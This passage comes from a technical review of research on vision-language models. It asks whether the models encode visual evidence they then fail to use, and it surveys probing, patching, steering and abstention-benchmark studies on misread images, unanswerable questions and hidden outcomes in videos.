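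The split into successes and failures is also doubtful for some models. InternVL2 succeeded on 58% of pictures by the last-layer count, but Nooralahzadeh and colleagues give its accuracy as 83.6% in a later experiment on 293 of the same pictures. The likely reason is that the model often starts its answer with a word that isn't a colour. In InternVL2 and LLaVA-Next, the seen colour ranked between 69th and 559th among all tokens at the last layer, so comparing it with the usual colour there was a poor guide to the eventual answer. Some of the answers counted as failures for InternVL2 were probably correct.

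The study reports that, across seven models, the size of the seen colour's lead at the last layer predicts a model's success rate (rank correlation 0.847), while encoding strength doesn't (0.198). The first correlation is close to circular because the same lead defines success.

To test whether the visual information affected the answers, the researchers replaced hidden states from the blue banana run with those from a yellow banana run (*patching*). Replacing them at every token changed between 60% and 84% of answers from the seen colour to the usual one, and the image tokens accounted for most of the effect. Correct answers therefore depended on the visual information at the patched layers. This leaves open whether the model could have used that information when it failed, because patching removed the information about blue but never restored it.

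Steering comes closer to testing that. The researchers steered at every token with the average difference between the hidden states for recoloured and ordinary pictures. A second version used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that splits hidden states into many features, to strengthen features typical of recoloured pictures and weaken those typical of ordinary ones. At the best layer for each of three models, accuracy rose by 1.4 to 3.8 points. The largest gain was for InternVL2, where steering corrected 14 answers and made 3 correct answers wrong. Steering made at least one correct answer wrong in five of the six combinations of model and method.

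The steering was the same for every picture, so it couldn't have supplied the colour of a particular blue banana. The corrected answers almost certainly drew the colour from the image. But the gains were small, and most of InternVL2's original 48 or so wrong answers remained wrong. Steering also worked best in early layers, where it may have strengthened the model's encoding of the colour as well as its use of it.

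### Looking at the right place

Researchers can also check whether a model found the evidence by measuring its attention. In *Seeing but Not Believing*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) used pictures in which people had boxed the region containing the answer. The models' deeper layers attended more to the boxed region than to the rest of the picture, even when the models answered wrongly.

The researchers used this finding to improve the models' answers. They picked the 10% of layers whose attention best matched the boxes on a small sample, averaged the attention in those layers for each new picture, and darkened the areas that received little attention. The model then answered from the altered picture. Across eight models and four datasets about reading text in images, the share of exactly correct answers rose by an average of 5.67 percentage points.

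Attention shows where a model takes information from, but not what it extracts. A model can attend to a speed limit sign and still read 50 as 60. Darkening the surroundings may also make the text easier to read, in which case the gain comes from better perception.

Liu and colleagues had technical trouble extracting attention from the LLaVA-NeXT and InternVL3.5 models, four of the eight tested, so they used Qwen2.5-VL's attention to highlight the pictures for them. The largest gain, 11.1 points for LLaVA-NeXT-7B, is therefore weak evidence of what LLaVA's own attention had picked out. The Qwen and Gemma models, which used their own attention, gained 4.6 to 6.5 points.

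### Listing the evidence and then ignoring it

A model that writes down what it sees gives more direct evidence, since it can read its own text. Dai and colleagues tested this in *Seeing Is Not Enough*, a paper built around the distinction between perceptual failure and process failure. They asked questions such as "What color is the car?" about pictures with several cars. The right response was to list the possibilities or ask which car the user meant.

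The table shows how often five models gave a single answer instead, on pictures from the COCO dataset. In one condition, the models first had to list the candidates. In another, the pictures had visual markings. In the last, the models also had to inspect the candidates, judge whether only one fitted, and then decide.

| Model | No help | List first | Markings | Markings and procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
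| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.5% | 54.7% | 98.9% | 9.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 95.8% | 48.9% | 90.2% | 8.5% |
| GLM-4.6V | 99% | 62% | 95% | 12% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 100% | 85% | 100% | 9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 10% | 24% | 11% |

Markings alone barely helped four of the models, but the procedure removed most of their errors without making the models ask for clarification when only one object fitted. Either the list or the markings alone was enough for Gemini.

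According to the paper's abstract, models that correctly list the candidates give a single answer more than 95% of the time. That figure matches the condition without help, in which nobody asked the models for a list. When the models had to list the candidates, the rate was between 10% and 85%, which is the better estimate of process failure. Even this may be too high, because a model might reasonably take "the car" to mean the most prominent one. The procedure told the models to check for other candidates, so it may have changed how they understood the question as well as how they used the evidence.

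Dai and colleagues also asked models to identify the stage of an activity, such as whether a tool had already touched an object. Average accuracy was 40.3% without help, 40.8% with a general procedure, and 73.4% with a prompt that gave part of the answer by naming the two stages to distinguish and explaining how to check. In a smaller test on changes in an object's physical state, models that had to identify the two stages themselves reached 47.8%, hardly better than the 46.1% with the general procedure. Many of these errors may come from not knowing which detail matters, rather than from ignoring a detail the model had already found.

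### Whether the probe reads the picture

A probe can recover a property that the image doesn't show. *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders* (2026) found that probes could recover an object's usual colour from greyscale pictures. A probe that outputs "yellow" may partly be detecting that the object is a banana.

Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026) show in *Decodable Is Not Grounded* how combining probing with steering can mislead researchers. They asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B where one object lay relative to another. For above and below, a probe recovered the right answer 94% of the time, but the model answered correctly only 59% of the time, where chance is 50%. Steering raised the model's accuracy to 79%, which made it seem that the model already knew the answers and steering had helped it use them.

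The researchers then replaced the picture with a plain grey image. The model's accuracy was 60%, and steering raised it by 19 points, compared with 21 with the real picture. The model wasn't using the picture for these questions, and steering had mostly amplified a habit of answering "above". But for left and right questions, accuracy fell from 82% to 49% without the picture. For front and back questions, it rose from 31% to 45%, so the model had been using a real visual cue the wrong way round.

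The habit can't explain the probe's 94% score. "Below" was the right answer to 69% of the questions, so a probe that always gave the same answer would score at most 69%. The probe may have used the names of the objects, since a lamp usually hangs above a table, or it may have found visual information that the model didn't use. Liao and colleagues applied the grey-image test to the answers and the steering gains. Applying it to the probe would distinguish between these explanations.

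*From Perception to Integration* (2026) compared probes trained on image tokens with probes given only the question. The question-only probes scored near chance on three of the four tasks, which makes it much more likely that the successful probes relied on information from the image.

### Whether later layers can use what the probe finds

Later layers may be unable to use information in a hidden state because of its form or because it appears too late, as can happen when a model is slow to recognise an entity. *From Perception to Integration* found that some labels could still be decoded from late layers, even though replacing the image tokens' states there no longer consistently affected the answer.

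There is good evidence that later layers can use visual information about colour. Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, showed models a recoloured object, such as a blue strawberry, and asked what colour it usually is. When a model correctly answered "red", they switched off 2.5% to 4.8% of its attention heads, the units that move information between tokens. The answer changed to the colour in the picture in 68% to 96% of these cases, so that colour had remained available while the heads favoured "red". The original answers weren't failures, though, because the question asked for the usual colour.

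Vankadaru and DuTell (2026), in *Believing Is Seeing*, tried to repair actual failures. One of their pictures shows a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder instead of the usual parrot. They found the 20 attention heads that pushed the answer most strongly towards the pictured object, then tripled how far each head's output departed from its average. This reversed 12% to 33% of the decisions that had gone against the picture, depending on the model. It worked better than amplifying random heads from the same layers in eight of nine models, but in only five of nine on a second set of pictures. The evidence was therefore usable in some failures. In the unrepaired cases, the heads may have had no evidence to amplify, or the intervention may have been too crude.

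Hidden states from another run can also repair a wrong answer. Dai, Wang and Xie (2026), in *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer*, showed models grids of cards listing items with a price, weight, colour and other attributes, and asked for a set of items that met several conditions. They then made one wrong item look attractive and kept the cases in which this turned a right answer into a wrong one. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, with four cards, patching in early hidden states from the matching original run restored 96% of the right answers, while states from an unrelated successful run restored none. This shows that later layers could use good states when they received them, but not that the failing run contained those states.

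### From encoded evidence to knowledge of failure

Even if the model encodes "blue" in a usable form, it might not represent that its answer, "yellow", is wrong. For that, it would need information about the mismatch between what it encoded and what it answers. A researcher can decode "blue", read the answer "yellow" and notice the conflict, but the model itself may not compare the two.

In the banana study, probes were as confident when the models answered wrongly as when they answered correctly. This supports the claim that the models encoded the visual evidence in both cases, but it also means that probe confidence can't be used to identify wrong answers. The distance between hidden states hardly helped either, predicting success across 3,451 answers with an AUROC of only 0.528.

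Dai, Wang and Xie found that Qwen2.5-VL-3B correctly answered every question about the individual cards in 362 of 400 eight-card grids, yet chose a valid set in only 5.8% of those 362 cases. In four models, they also found that information about the solution was easier to recover from the hidden states just before the answer than information about whether the model would fail. Probes on those states could tell whether an item belonged to the correct set with an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.73, but predicted whether the model would answer correctly with an AUROC of only 0.52 to 0.61.

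This doesn't rule out a separate failure signal elsewhere in the model, but decoding the content of an image can't establish one. Each step of the argument needs its own control:

| Claim | Control needed | Studies that ran it |
|---|---|---|
| The probe reads the picture | Remove the picture and train or test the probe again | *From Perception to Integration*, with question-only probes |
| The evidence is present when the model fails | Test the probe on the failures separately | Nooralahzadeh and colleagues, perhaps with coarse labels |
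| Later layers can use the evidence | Repair failures and compare with a random or mismatched intervention | Vankadaru and DuTell; Dai, Wang and Xie, with states from another run |
| The repair depends on the picture | Repeat it with a blank image | Liao and colleagues |
| The model represents its failure | Predict errors among questions of equal difficulty, then change that signal and check whether the model reacts | Dai, Wang and Xie ran the prediction, within grids of equal size |

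### A common third case

When a model is shown a blue banana and says it is yellow, the error is hard to classify as either a failure to see or a failure to reason, because the model may have encoded the colour and the question requires almost no reasoning.

Wrong answers of this kind are common when a picture contradicts expectations. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) examined cases where two Qwen models gave the familiar count for an edited picture, such as four legs for an animal shown with five. A probe assigned the true count a probability above 50% at some intermediate layer in 49.8% of these cases for the 3B model and 62.5% for the 7B model. In the remaining cases, the probability never passed 50%, so perception may well have failed.

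Ding and colleagues' box-drawing test gave a lower share on the same benchmark, with about 28% of Qwen3-VL-8B's wrong answers classed as "seen, not used". The two tests used different models. The box-drawing test also probably undercounts these errors, because a model may see a leg but box it badly, while the probe test probably overcounts them, because it accepts a success at any one of many layers. On V\*, where the difficulty is finding small objects, only about 6% of Qwen3-VL-8B's errors were of this kind. The high shares therefore apply to pictures made to conflict with a habit, not to visual questions in general.

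Use failures also depend partly on how well the model sees. In ten of the eleven models that Vankadaru and DuTell tested, both a blurrier picture and a stronger expectation made the model more likely to contradict the image. When they blurred the whole picture and then restored only the unexpected object, the share of answers that followed the image rose by 10 to 35 points. Sharpening an object that was already clear didn't help, and cropping the picture to the object usually made things worse. A new photograph may therefore correct a use failure if the first one was blurred, but probably not if the object was already clear.

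Low confidence won't reliably reveal these errors either. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) describes six examples that three models all got wrong with an answer probability above 0.99. The visual evidence was detectable in the encoder, yet removing the relevant part of the picture barely changed the answers.

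## Internal signals that the input could not be read

A model that encodes blue but answers "yellow" may have no internal sign of the error. It would be more useful to have a signal that the model did not get the information it needed from the picture. The picture may be missing, it may hide the decisive part, or the model may misread a picture that shows everything.

*To See or To Please* (2026) replaced photographs with blank images and trained linear probes on the hidden states of nine VLMs to tell the two apart. The probes could do so at every layer. Yet the models made up answers about the blank images at rates from 1.1% to 99.4%, depending on the model, so a failure to detect the blank doesn't explain those answers. The paper doesn't claim that the models use the information the probes detected when they generate answers. A blank image is also the easiest case to detect, and real failures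 are usually subtler.

### Probes for misread text

*Reading Between the Lines* (Yao, Kulshrestha and colleagues, 2025) studies questions about text in images and videos. One example is a 50 mph sign that a model misreads as 60. The paper's method, Latent Representation Probing, predicts from a model's internal state whether its answer is wrong, so that a system can withhold the answer.

They record two things while the model writes. The first is the hidden state at each layer, averaged over the tokens of the answer:

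$$h_{\text{out}}^{(\ell)} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} h_{t_j}^{(\ell)},$$

where $m$ is the number of answer tokens and $h_{t_j}^{(\ell)}$ is the hidden state of the $j$-th one at layer $\ell$. The second is how much attention the answer tokens pay to each input token. Yao and colleagues compared three ways of building a probe from these records:

- The *concatenated* probe joins the records from all layers into one long input.
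- The *visual-focused* probe uses only attention to the visual tokens, averaged so that each attention head contributes one number.
- The *ensemble* trains a separate small network for each layer, keeps the five that do best on validation data and takes a majority vote. If at least three of the five accept the answer, the system gives it. Otherwise, it abstains.

The training label is the dataset's score for the answer, with partial credit for partly correct text. It does not record why an answer is wrong.

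The main measure is abstention accuracy, the share of answers that are either right and given or wrong and withheld. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 answers right. If the probe lets through 50 of those and blocks 25 of the 40 wrong ones, abstention accuracy is 0.75. The table compares the hidden-state ensemble with the two strongest alternatives. One is a VLM fine-tuned to judge whether an answer is correct. The other is self-consistency, which samples five answers and measures how well they agree.

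| Dataset | Qwen2.5-VL-7B: judge / self-consistency / ensemble | Gemma 3 12B: judge / self-consistency / ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| OCRBench v2 (broad mix of text tasks) | 0.768 / 0.677 / 0.789 | 0.760 / 0.743 / 0.797 |
| SEED-Bench-2-Plus (charts, maps, web pages) | 0.737 / 0.636 / 0.763 | 0.667 / 0.735 / 0.748 |
| HierText (scenes and documents) | 0.749 / 0.625 / 0.709 | 0.632 / 0.771 / 0.715 |
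| EgoTextVQA (first-person video) | 0.634 / 0.644 / 0.738 | 0.607 / 0.608 / 0.647 |
| Average | 0.722 / 0.646 / 0.750 | 0.667 / 0.714 / 0.727 |

Yao and colleagues report an average gain of 7.6% over the best baseline. In percentage points the gain is smaller, at 2.8 points over the better alternative for Qwen and 1.3 for Gemma. The clearest gain is on video, where the ensemble beat the judge for Qwen by ten points. The judge withheld practically every answer and still scored 0.634, because about 63% of the answers were wrong.

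On three of the four datasets, probes on single layers did best in the middle of the network, around layers 15 to 20 in Qwen and 20 to 30 in Gemma, and got worse towards the output. On OCRBench v2, accuracy stayed high in the later layers. Yao and colleagues link the decline to earlier findings that training a raw model to be an assistant distorts confidence near the output.

### A general sign of low confidence

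To find out what the probes had learned, Yao and colleagues took probes trained on ordinary HierText questions and tested them on four altered versions of that dataset. In three versions, they covered text with white boxes, added noise to the image, or had another model rewrite the question to ask about text that wasn't there. In the fourth, they left the image and question unchanged but started the model's answer with a phrase such as "I'm not sure". Average abstention accuracy was 0.825, and in seven of eight cases the hidden-state ensemble did better than it had on the original dataset.

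The fourth version is the best test of whether the probes respond only to unreadable input. They reacted to the inserted phrase even though the image was as readable as before, so they seem to detect low confidence in general. In the road sign example, such a probe could show that "25 minutes" is doubtful, but not whether a new photograph would help.

The 0.825 is also less impressive than it looks, because almost every answer is wrong when a box covers the text, so a system that always abstained would score close to 1. Yao and colleagues compare the figure with accuracy on the original questions, where right and wrong answers are mixed, so the task is harder. A probe that rejected anything unusual would also do well on the altered versions. Pictures with a box over an irrelevant area would test for this, since the model could still answer correctly.

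The probes transferred poorly to other datasets, and less well than they did to new disturbances of familiar material. Across both models, the ensemble averaged 0.74 on the dataset it was trained on and 0.61 on the other three. The worst case was Qwen's probe for charts, maps and web pages, which fell from 0.763 to 0.537. Self-consistency, which needs only a threshold from the first dataset, averaged 0.68 on the others. Training on the broad OCRBench v2 raised the ensemble's average on unfamiliar datasets to 0.67.

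### Attention maps compared with hidden states

People often judge whether a model saw something by looking at a heat map of its attention. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (Mann, Saravanan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a sharply focused map means a reliable answer. Its VLM Reliability Probe measures how spread out attention is and how many separate clusters it forms, then compares these measures with hidden-state probes. Across 3,090 questions, correctness had almost no correlation with the number of clusters (0.001) or the spread (−0.012).

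The table gives AUROC for predicting correct answers on 1,000 yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a picture.

| Signal | LLaVA-1.5-7B | PaliGemma-3B | Qwen2-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape of the attention map | 0.503 | 0.505 | 0.501 |
| Answer probability | 0.541 | 0.554 | 0.532 |
| Agreement among ten sampled answers | 0.782 | 0.808 | 0.793 |
| Probe on the best layer's hidden states | 0.956 | 0.738 | 0.971 |

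The models do rely on the image patches they attend to. Hiding the 30% that received the most attention lowered accuracy by 8.2 points in LLaVA and 11.3 in PaliGemma. Attention also carries some information about errors, though not in the features a person would notice in a heat map. A larger probe trained on all 32 layers of LLaVA's attention reached 0.725. This fits Yao and colleagues' success with the visual-focused probe, which also learned from many attention heads.

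In one case, PaliGemma was given a picture of a dog with a red collar and answered "No" when asked whether the dog wore one. Its attention was concentrated on a single area. The logit lens showed "Yes" gaining through the first ten layers before the model suppressed it around layer 14. The hidden-state probe flagged the answer as unreliable. The error looks more like a failure to use visual information than a failure to see, but the probe would give the same warning for either, because Mann and colleagues also trained it on right and wrong answers without recording the cause of the errors.

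The probe's advantage depends on the task. *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks*, a companion paper by Mann, Xia and colleagues (2026), adds two sets of open questions, one about general scenes and one about text in images. The probe beat answer probability in only three of six comparisons. On general scenes, the probe scored 0.745 and answer probability 0.559 for LLaVA, but for PaliGemma the probe scored 0.795 and answer probability 0.892. Yes-or-no questions may also inflate a probe's score. If most of a model's errors are false claims that an object is present, a probe can score higher by detecting that the model is about to say "yes".

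Mann and colleagues also switched off the five units in LLaVA's hidden state that a probe relied on most. Accuracy on object-identification questions fell from 100% to 91.7%, while switching off five random units had no effect. The five units therefore help LLaVA answer. The test doesn't show that LLaVA monitors its own reliability, because that would require evidence that switching off the units changes when LLaVA declines or hedges.

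### Videos that withhold the outcome

Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni (2026), in *TRAPSBench*, looked for a signal that the model itself could act on. Their benchmark has 1,404 matched pairs built with a physics simulator. Each pair has a *control*, a video and question with a definite answer, and a *void*, in which one change makes the answer impossible to determine. There are four sets:

- **Occlusion (202 pairs):** an opaque wall hides the outcome, such as where a ball ends up.
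- **Chaotic scenes (500 pairs):** the void video stops before the outcome of an unpredictable process, such as tumbling dice.
- **Ill-posed questions (202 and 500 pairs):** the control video stays the same, but the question has no answer. One example is "What is the weight of the red color?"

A model that always abstains would catch every void, and one that never abstains could still answer every control. To penalise both, Pramono and colleagues define the Penalized Epistemic Calibration Score (PECS):

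$$\text{PECS} = \text{Acc} \times \max(0,\ \text{AbsRec} - \text{FalseAbs}),$$

where Acc is the share of controls that the model answers correctly, AbsRec is the share of voids on which it abstains, and FalseAbs is the share of controls on which it abstains. A model that gets 70% of controls right, abstains on 35% of voids and wrongly abstains on 5% of controls scores $0.70 \times (0.35 - 0.05) = 0.21$. Always abstaining gives 0, because no control is answered. Never abstaining also gives 0, because the bracket is 0.

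The researchers tested 16 models with two main prompts. The standard prompt describes the model as part of a robot and asks for a final answer, without mentioning abstention. The guided prompt also tells the model to say "I don't know" if the evidence is insufficient. Three AI judges voted on whether the model abstained in each response. Each figure in the table is an average over the four sets, so PECS differs slightly from the product of the averages.

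| Model | Correct on controls, standard | Abstains on voids: standard → guided | PECS: standard → guided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63% | 49% → 78% | 0.292 → 0.467 |
| Qwen3-VL 235B Instruct | 70% | 38% → 66% | 0.246 → 0.441 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68% | 35% → 71% | 0.224 → 0.448 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, no thinking | 65% | 34% → 63% | 0.199 → 0.376 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72% | 30% → 83% | 0.199 → 0.564 |
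| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low reasoning | 72% | 30% → 86% | 0.197 → 0.568 |
| Qwen3-VL 235B Thinking | 66% | 29% → 74% | 0.180 → 0.446 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 47% | 43% → 76% | 0.160 → 0.215 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 54% | 28% → 39% | 0.142 → 0.155 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 68% | 24% → 47% | 0.141 → 0.296 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 72% | 18% → 64% | 0.126 → 0.447 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B | 35% | 35% → 46% | 0.079 → 0.101 |
| GPT-5, no reasoning | 64% | 12% → 66% | 0.071 → 0.402 |
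| GPT-5, high reasoning | 70% | 10% → 57% | 0.064 → 0.400 |
| GPT-5, medium reasoning | 69% | 9% → 57% | 0.057 → 0.388 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 65% | 3% → 34% | 0.018 → 0.224 |

Adding a sentence to the prompt that invited abstention raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's abstention rate on voids from 30% to 83%, while its wrong abstentions on controls rose only from 1.5% to 4.2%. The model could often distinguish voids from controls but usually didn't abstain without the invitation. This may be partly because the standard prompt asks for a final answer. With the added sentence, Gemma 4 E4B mainly became more cautious, wrongly abstaining on 26% of controls.

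Models typically noticed a faulty question about four times as often as missing visual evidence. They also noticed some visual gaps more than others, abstaining on average across models on 41% of voids in which two balls raced through a tunnel, but never on those that asked whether a block would slide off or whether a ball would clear a barrier. *Seeing Isn't Knowing* (2026) found similar difficulty with questions about objects hidden from view. No model in that study had both precision and recall above 55% when deciding which questions to decline.

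### Doubt in the reasoning, none in the answer

Thinking before answering made some models abstain more often and others less often. With the standard prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash abstained on 49% of voids with thinking and 34% without it. The thinking version of Qwen3-VL 235B abstained on 29%, compared with 38% for the ordinary version. Cutting Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning budget made almost no difference.

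Pramono and colleagues then examined about 100 void responses from each of six models, all cases in which the model had answered instead of abstaining. An AI judge, whose labels matched those of two human annotators 93% of the time, found that 87% to 99% of the responses described something the video didn't show. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, described an object that entered from the right, hit a wall at 3.2 seconds and bounced back, although the object's motion was entirely hidden.

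In the models that reason before answering, 17% to 24% of these responses included doubts in the reasoning that were missing from the final answer. The rate was highest in Qwen3-VL Thinking. Pramono and colleagues suspect that its training rewarded fluent, committed reasoning without penalising speculation, but they didn't test this.

A judge would label the bouncing object a perception failure, but the model may have registered that the motion was hidden.

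### Decoding the missing evidence

Pramono and colleagues searched three open models for internal signals that the input could not be read. Probes trained and tested within one set reached an AUROC of 1.0 from the first layer. This is weak evidence because a wall is visible in every occlusion void, so a probe can succeed by detecting walls.

They therefore trained each probe on one set and tested it on another. A probe that detects only walls should fail on chaotic scenes, which have none, and one that detects only odd wording should fail when only the video changes. They also repeated the test using only voids that the model answered instead of abstaining, paired with their controls. The table gives average AUROC for all items, then for this restricted group.

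| What changes between training and test | Qwen3-VL-8B | Gemma 4 E4B | LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing evidence ↔ ill-posed question, same scenes | 0.851 / 0.823 | 0.881 / 0.822 | 0.913 / 0.908 |
| Occlusion ↔ chaotic scenes, same kind of void | 0.726 / 0.718 | 0.861 / 0.787 | 0.758 / 0.732 |
| Both | 0.795 / 0.783 | 0.833 / 0.725 | 0.722 / 0.716 |

Qwen's best result was 0.913, for a probe trained on walls and tested on ill-posed questions about chaotic scenes. The score was still 0.866 in the restricted group, so the hidden states separated voids from controls even where the output showed no sign of a problem. The weakest result was 0.573, for a probe trained on ill-posed questions about chaotic scenes and tested on those about occlusion scenes. In the restricted group it scored 0.507, about chance.

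The signal also seems to depend on how conspicuous the gap is. A simpler classifier, which assigned each item to the nearer of two average hidden states, detected 89% of voids with the outcome behind a wall, but only 34% of those at a tunnel exit and 7% of those with tumbling dice.

### Steering models into "I don't know"

To test whether the signal affects behaviour, Pramono and colleagues steered the models with the *void direction*, which is the average hidden state for voids minus the average for controls, scaled to length 1. They added it at one layer, with a strength of up to 10, while the model answered controls from another set. They subtracted it on voids. The table shows how often the models abstained before and after steering at full strength.

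| Videos and prompt | Qwen3-VL-8B | Gemma 4 E4B | LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls, direction added, standard prompt | 0% → 1% | 3% → 17% | 13% → 50% |
| Controls, direction added, guided prompt | 11% → 54% | 25% → 39% | 16% → 50% |
| Voids, direction subtracted, standard prompt | 10% → 4% | 47% → 40% | 41% → 35% |
| Voids, direction subtracted, guided prompt | 67% → 32% | 78% → 70% | 52% → 34% |

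Steering made Qwen abstain on over half of the videos it could have answered when given the guided prompt, but had almost no effect with the standard prompt. Pramono and colleagues conclude that the underlying signal is present with either prompt, and that the prompt controls whether Qwen expresses it. The prompt has only partial control in Gemma and none in LLaVA.

The subtraction results are better evidence of whether the model normally uses this direction. Adding the vector could produce "I don't know" through a mechanism that the model never normally uses. Subtracting it reduced abstentions that the model would have made without intervention, which suggests that ordinary abstention depends partly on this direction. Pramono and colleagues caution that the direction might represent a general tendency to hedge, and they leave open how much of the model's natural abstention depends on it.

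The steering runs came before a review that led to corrections to the benchmark. In those runs, the guided Qwen3-VL-8B abstained on 76% of truncated chaotic videos before any steering, compared with 7.8% on the corrected benchmark. The question wording, number of frames and numerical precision changed between the two, so the steering percentages may not hold for the released version.

### One signal or several

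If models had a single signal for "I can't see enough", void directions from different sets would be similar. The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. In Qwen, the occlusion direction and the two directions from ill-posed questions had cosines of 0.19 to 0.25 with one another. The direction from truncated chaotic scenes was nearly orthogonal to all three, with cosines from −0.05 to 0.08.

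A cosine of 0.25 is an angle of about 76 degrees, so even the related directions differ a lot. It is still well above chance, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost orthogonal. But part of the overlap may come from the method, because the occlusion set and its ill-posed version use the same controls. Subtracting the same average from two unrelated averages gives a cosine of about 0.5 if all three are equally long. The cosine of 0.20 between occlusion and ill-posed questions about chaotic scenes is better evidence that the directions are related, since those sets have different controls.

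The steering results for Qwen don't follow the cosines closely. The table shows how often Qwen abstained on controls when steered at full strength with the guided prompt, for each source of the direction.

| Source of the void direction | Chaotic controls (18% before steering) | Occlusion controls (0% before steering) |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 90% | 46% |
| Ill-posed questions, occlusion scenes | 100% | 48% |
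| Truncated chaotic scenes | 70% | 2% |
| Ill-posed questions, chaotic scenes | 96% | 4% |

Pramono and colleagues interpret this as evidence that occlusion produces a general signal of missing evidence, whereas truncated chaotic scenes produce a specific one. They suggest that a wall makes the gap obvious, while a truncated scene looks intact. The occlusion controls support this interpretation, because only the two directions from occlusion scenes had much effect on them. The chaotic controls are less informative because all four directions worked on them, including the occlusion direction, which is nearly orthogonal to the chaotic one. The model may be easy to steer into abstaining on these videos, and steering with random directions would show how easy.

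The pattern of cosines also varies by model. In Gemma, the cosine was 0.52 between the two ill-posed directions but only 0.18 between the two visual ones. In LLaVA, no pair exceeded 0.32. So there is no good evidence for a single direction that represents "the input can't be read" across models.

### Shortcuts and the choice of layer

The tests across sets rule out the simplest shortcuts, but a wall and an early cut both remove the end of the action. A probe could therefore detect an unfinished event without detecting that the question depends on the missing part. Asking about something visible in a void video, such as the colour of the ball before it disappears, would distinguish these possibilities. The signal should vanish if it tracks unanswerable questions and remain if it tracks unfinished events.

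The choice of layer is another weakness. Pramono and colleagues trained each probe without labels from the test set, but reported whichever of Qwen's 37 layers scored best on that set. Controls and voids look different, so many directions will partly separate them, whether they rank voids above controls or the reverse. Picking the best layer favours directions that happen to have the right order. The best layers ranged from 2 to 36, which adds to the concern. The steering experiments used one layer per model for all sets, so they are less prone to this problem. Yao and colleagues and Mann and colleagues chose their layers on separate validation data.

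Ordinary photographs provide better evidence against shortcuts. *Out of Sight, Not Out of Clues* (2026) notes that earlier studies that changed the visual input did so by editing or removing it. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (He and Chen, 2026) used unedited photographs with questions that the pictures could or couldn't answer. He and Chen first checked older benchmarks for leaks. On one, a probe given only the question identified unanswerable questions with 90% accuracy. They filtered their own questions until probes given only the question or only the picture scored about 48%, no better than guessing.

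On this benchmark, eight open models abstained on only 11.4% of unanswerable questions when asked them directly. When asked whether each question was answerable, they recognised 78% of the unanswerable ones but also rejected 23% of the answerable ones. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, hidden states recorded during direct answering separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.90. He and Chen derived the direction for this test from the answerability prompt, so the same information was present under both prompts. The AUROC comes from one layer on the development data and may be slightly high, but neither a wall nor odd wording can easily explain it.

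Kim, Song and Lim (2026), in *Visual Dependence Does Not Imply Answerability*, found almost no signal in a similar search. They tested InstructBLIP, an older model, on 10,000 questions from UNK-VQA, a benchmark on which He and Chen had found little leakage. Answer probability, image-text similarity and several probes all had an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.54. The probes used the question representation and the output of the module that passes visual information to the language model, whereas He and Chen found their signal in the language model's later layers. The questions also differed, as 23% of Kim and colleagues' unanswerable cases needed specialised knowledge that no picture would supply. Their result shows that a warning of this kind isn't available in every model or from every part of one, though it doesn't refute the other findings.

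Kim and colleagues also hid the part of the picture that the question was about. InstructBLIP's confidence fell by 0.143 on average, compared with 0.026 when they hid a random area of the same size. But the size of the drop was no better than chance at predicting whether the question was answerable (AUROC 0.50), so a model can rely heavily on the image even when it lacks information it needs to answer.

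### Unanswerable questions are not reasoning failures

An ill-posed question is not a reasoning failure, since "What is the weight of the red color?" has no answer however well the model reasons. The overlap between occlusion and ill-posed questions therefore doesn't show that models use related signals for failures to see and failures to reason. If a model reads 50 on a road sign and then divides the wrong way round, the picture is clear and the question is sensible, so a signal for unanswerable questions should not activate. It should not activate for many misreadings either, because when the sign is legible and the model reads 60, the picture still contains the answer.

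TRAPSBench could provide a first test of this. Qwen3-VL-8B answered only 54% of the controls correctly, even though those videos showed the outcome. If the void probes flagged those errors too, they would be detecting general doubt, as Yao and colleagues' probes appear to. If they didn't, the signal would be specific to missing evidence. The test still wouldn't separate misreadings from bad reasoning, which would require probes trained on errors labelled by cause.

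## Probes that try to tell one source of failure from another

Probes for missing evidence or general doubt can't show why a model failed, because they weren't trained on errors sorted by cause. Vo and colleagues sorted errors this way, then trained probes to predict the cause from a model's internal state before it began its answer.

### Four decisions and five outcomes

The questions ask for a fact about something in a picture, such as which instrument a musician plays or where a frog lives. Some come from PopVQA, which covers celebrities, landmarks, logos and paintings, and the rest are about plants and animals in iNaturalist pictures. Vo and colleagues used four models: Gemma 3, Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3-VL and Llama 3.2 Vision. They dropped yes-or-no questions, either-or questions, and every question that any of the models answered correctly when shown a blank white canvas. That left 4,863 questions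 from PopVQA and 2,116 about species.

Each model gets its own labels, which come from a tree of four yes-or-no decisions:

1. Does the model recognise the entity? The researchers ask whether the picture shows, for example, the musician Hunter Hayes, then ask again with three other celebrities' names. The model must say yes to the right name and no to the others. Random answers would pass about 6% of the time.
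2. If it doesn't, is the picture at fault? The original pictures are mostly clear, so the researchers made poor ones. They took pictures that the model had recognised and added blur, noise, compression and a loss of resolution, in up to four steps of rising severity. The first version that the model no longer recognises counts as a *visual-evidence failure*. A clean picture that the model doesn't recognise counts as an *unknown entity*.
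3. If the model recognises the entity, does it answer the question correctly? If so, the outcome is a *success*.
4. If it answers wrongly, does it help to put the entity's name in the question? If the model now answers correctly, the outcome is an *unrecallable fact*. If it fails again, the outcome is an *unknown fact*.

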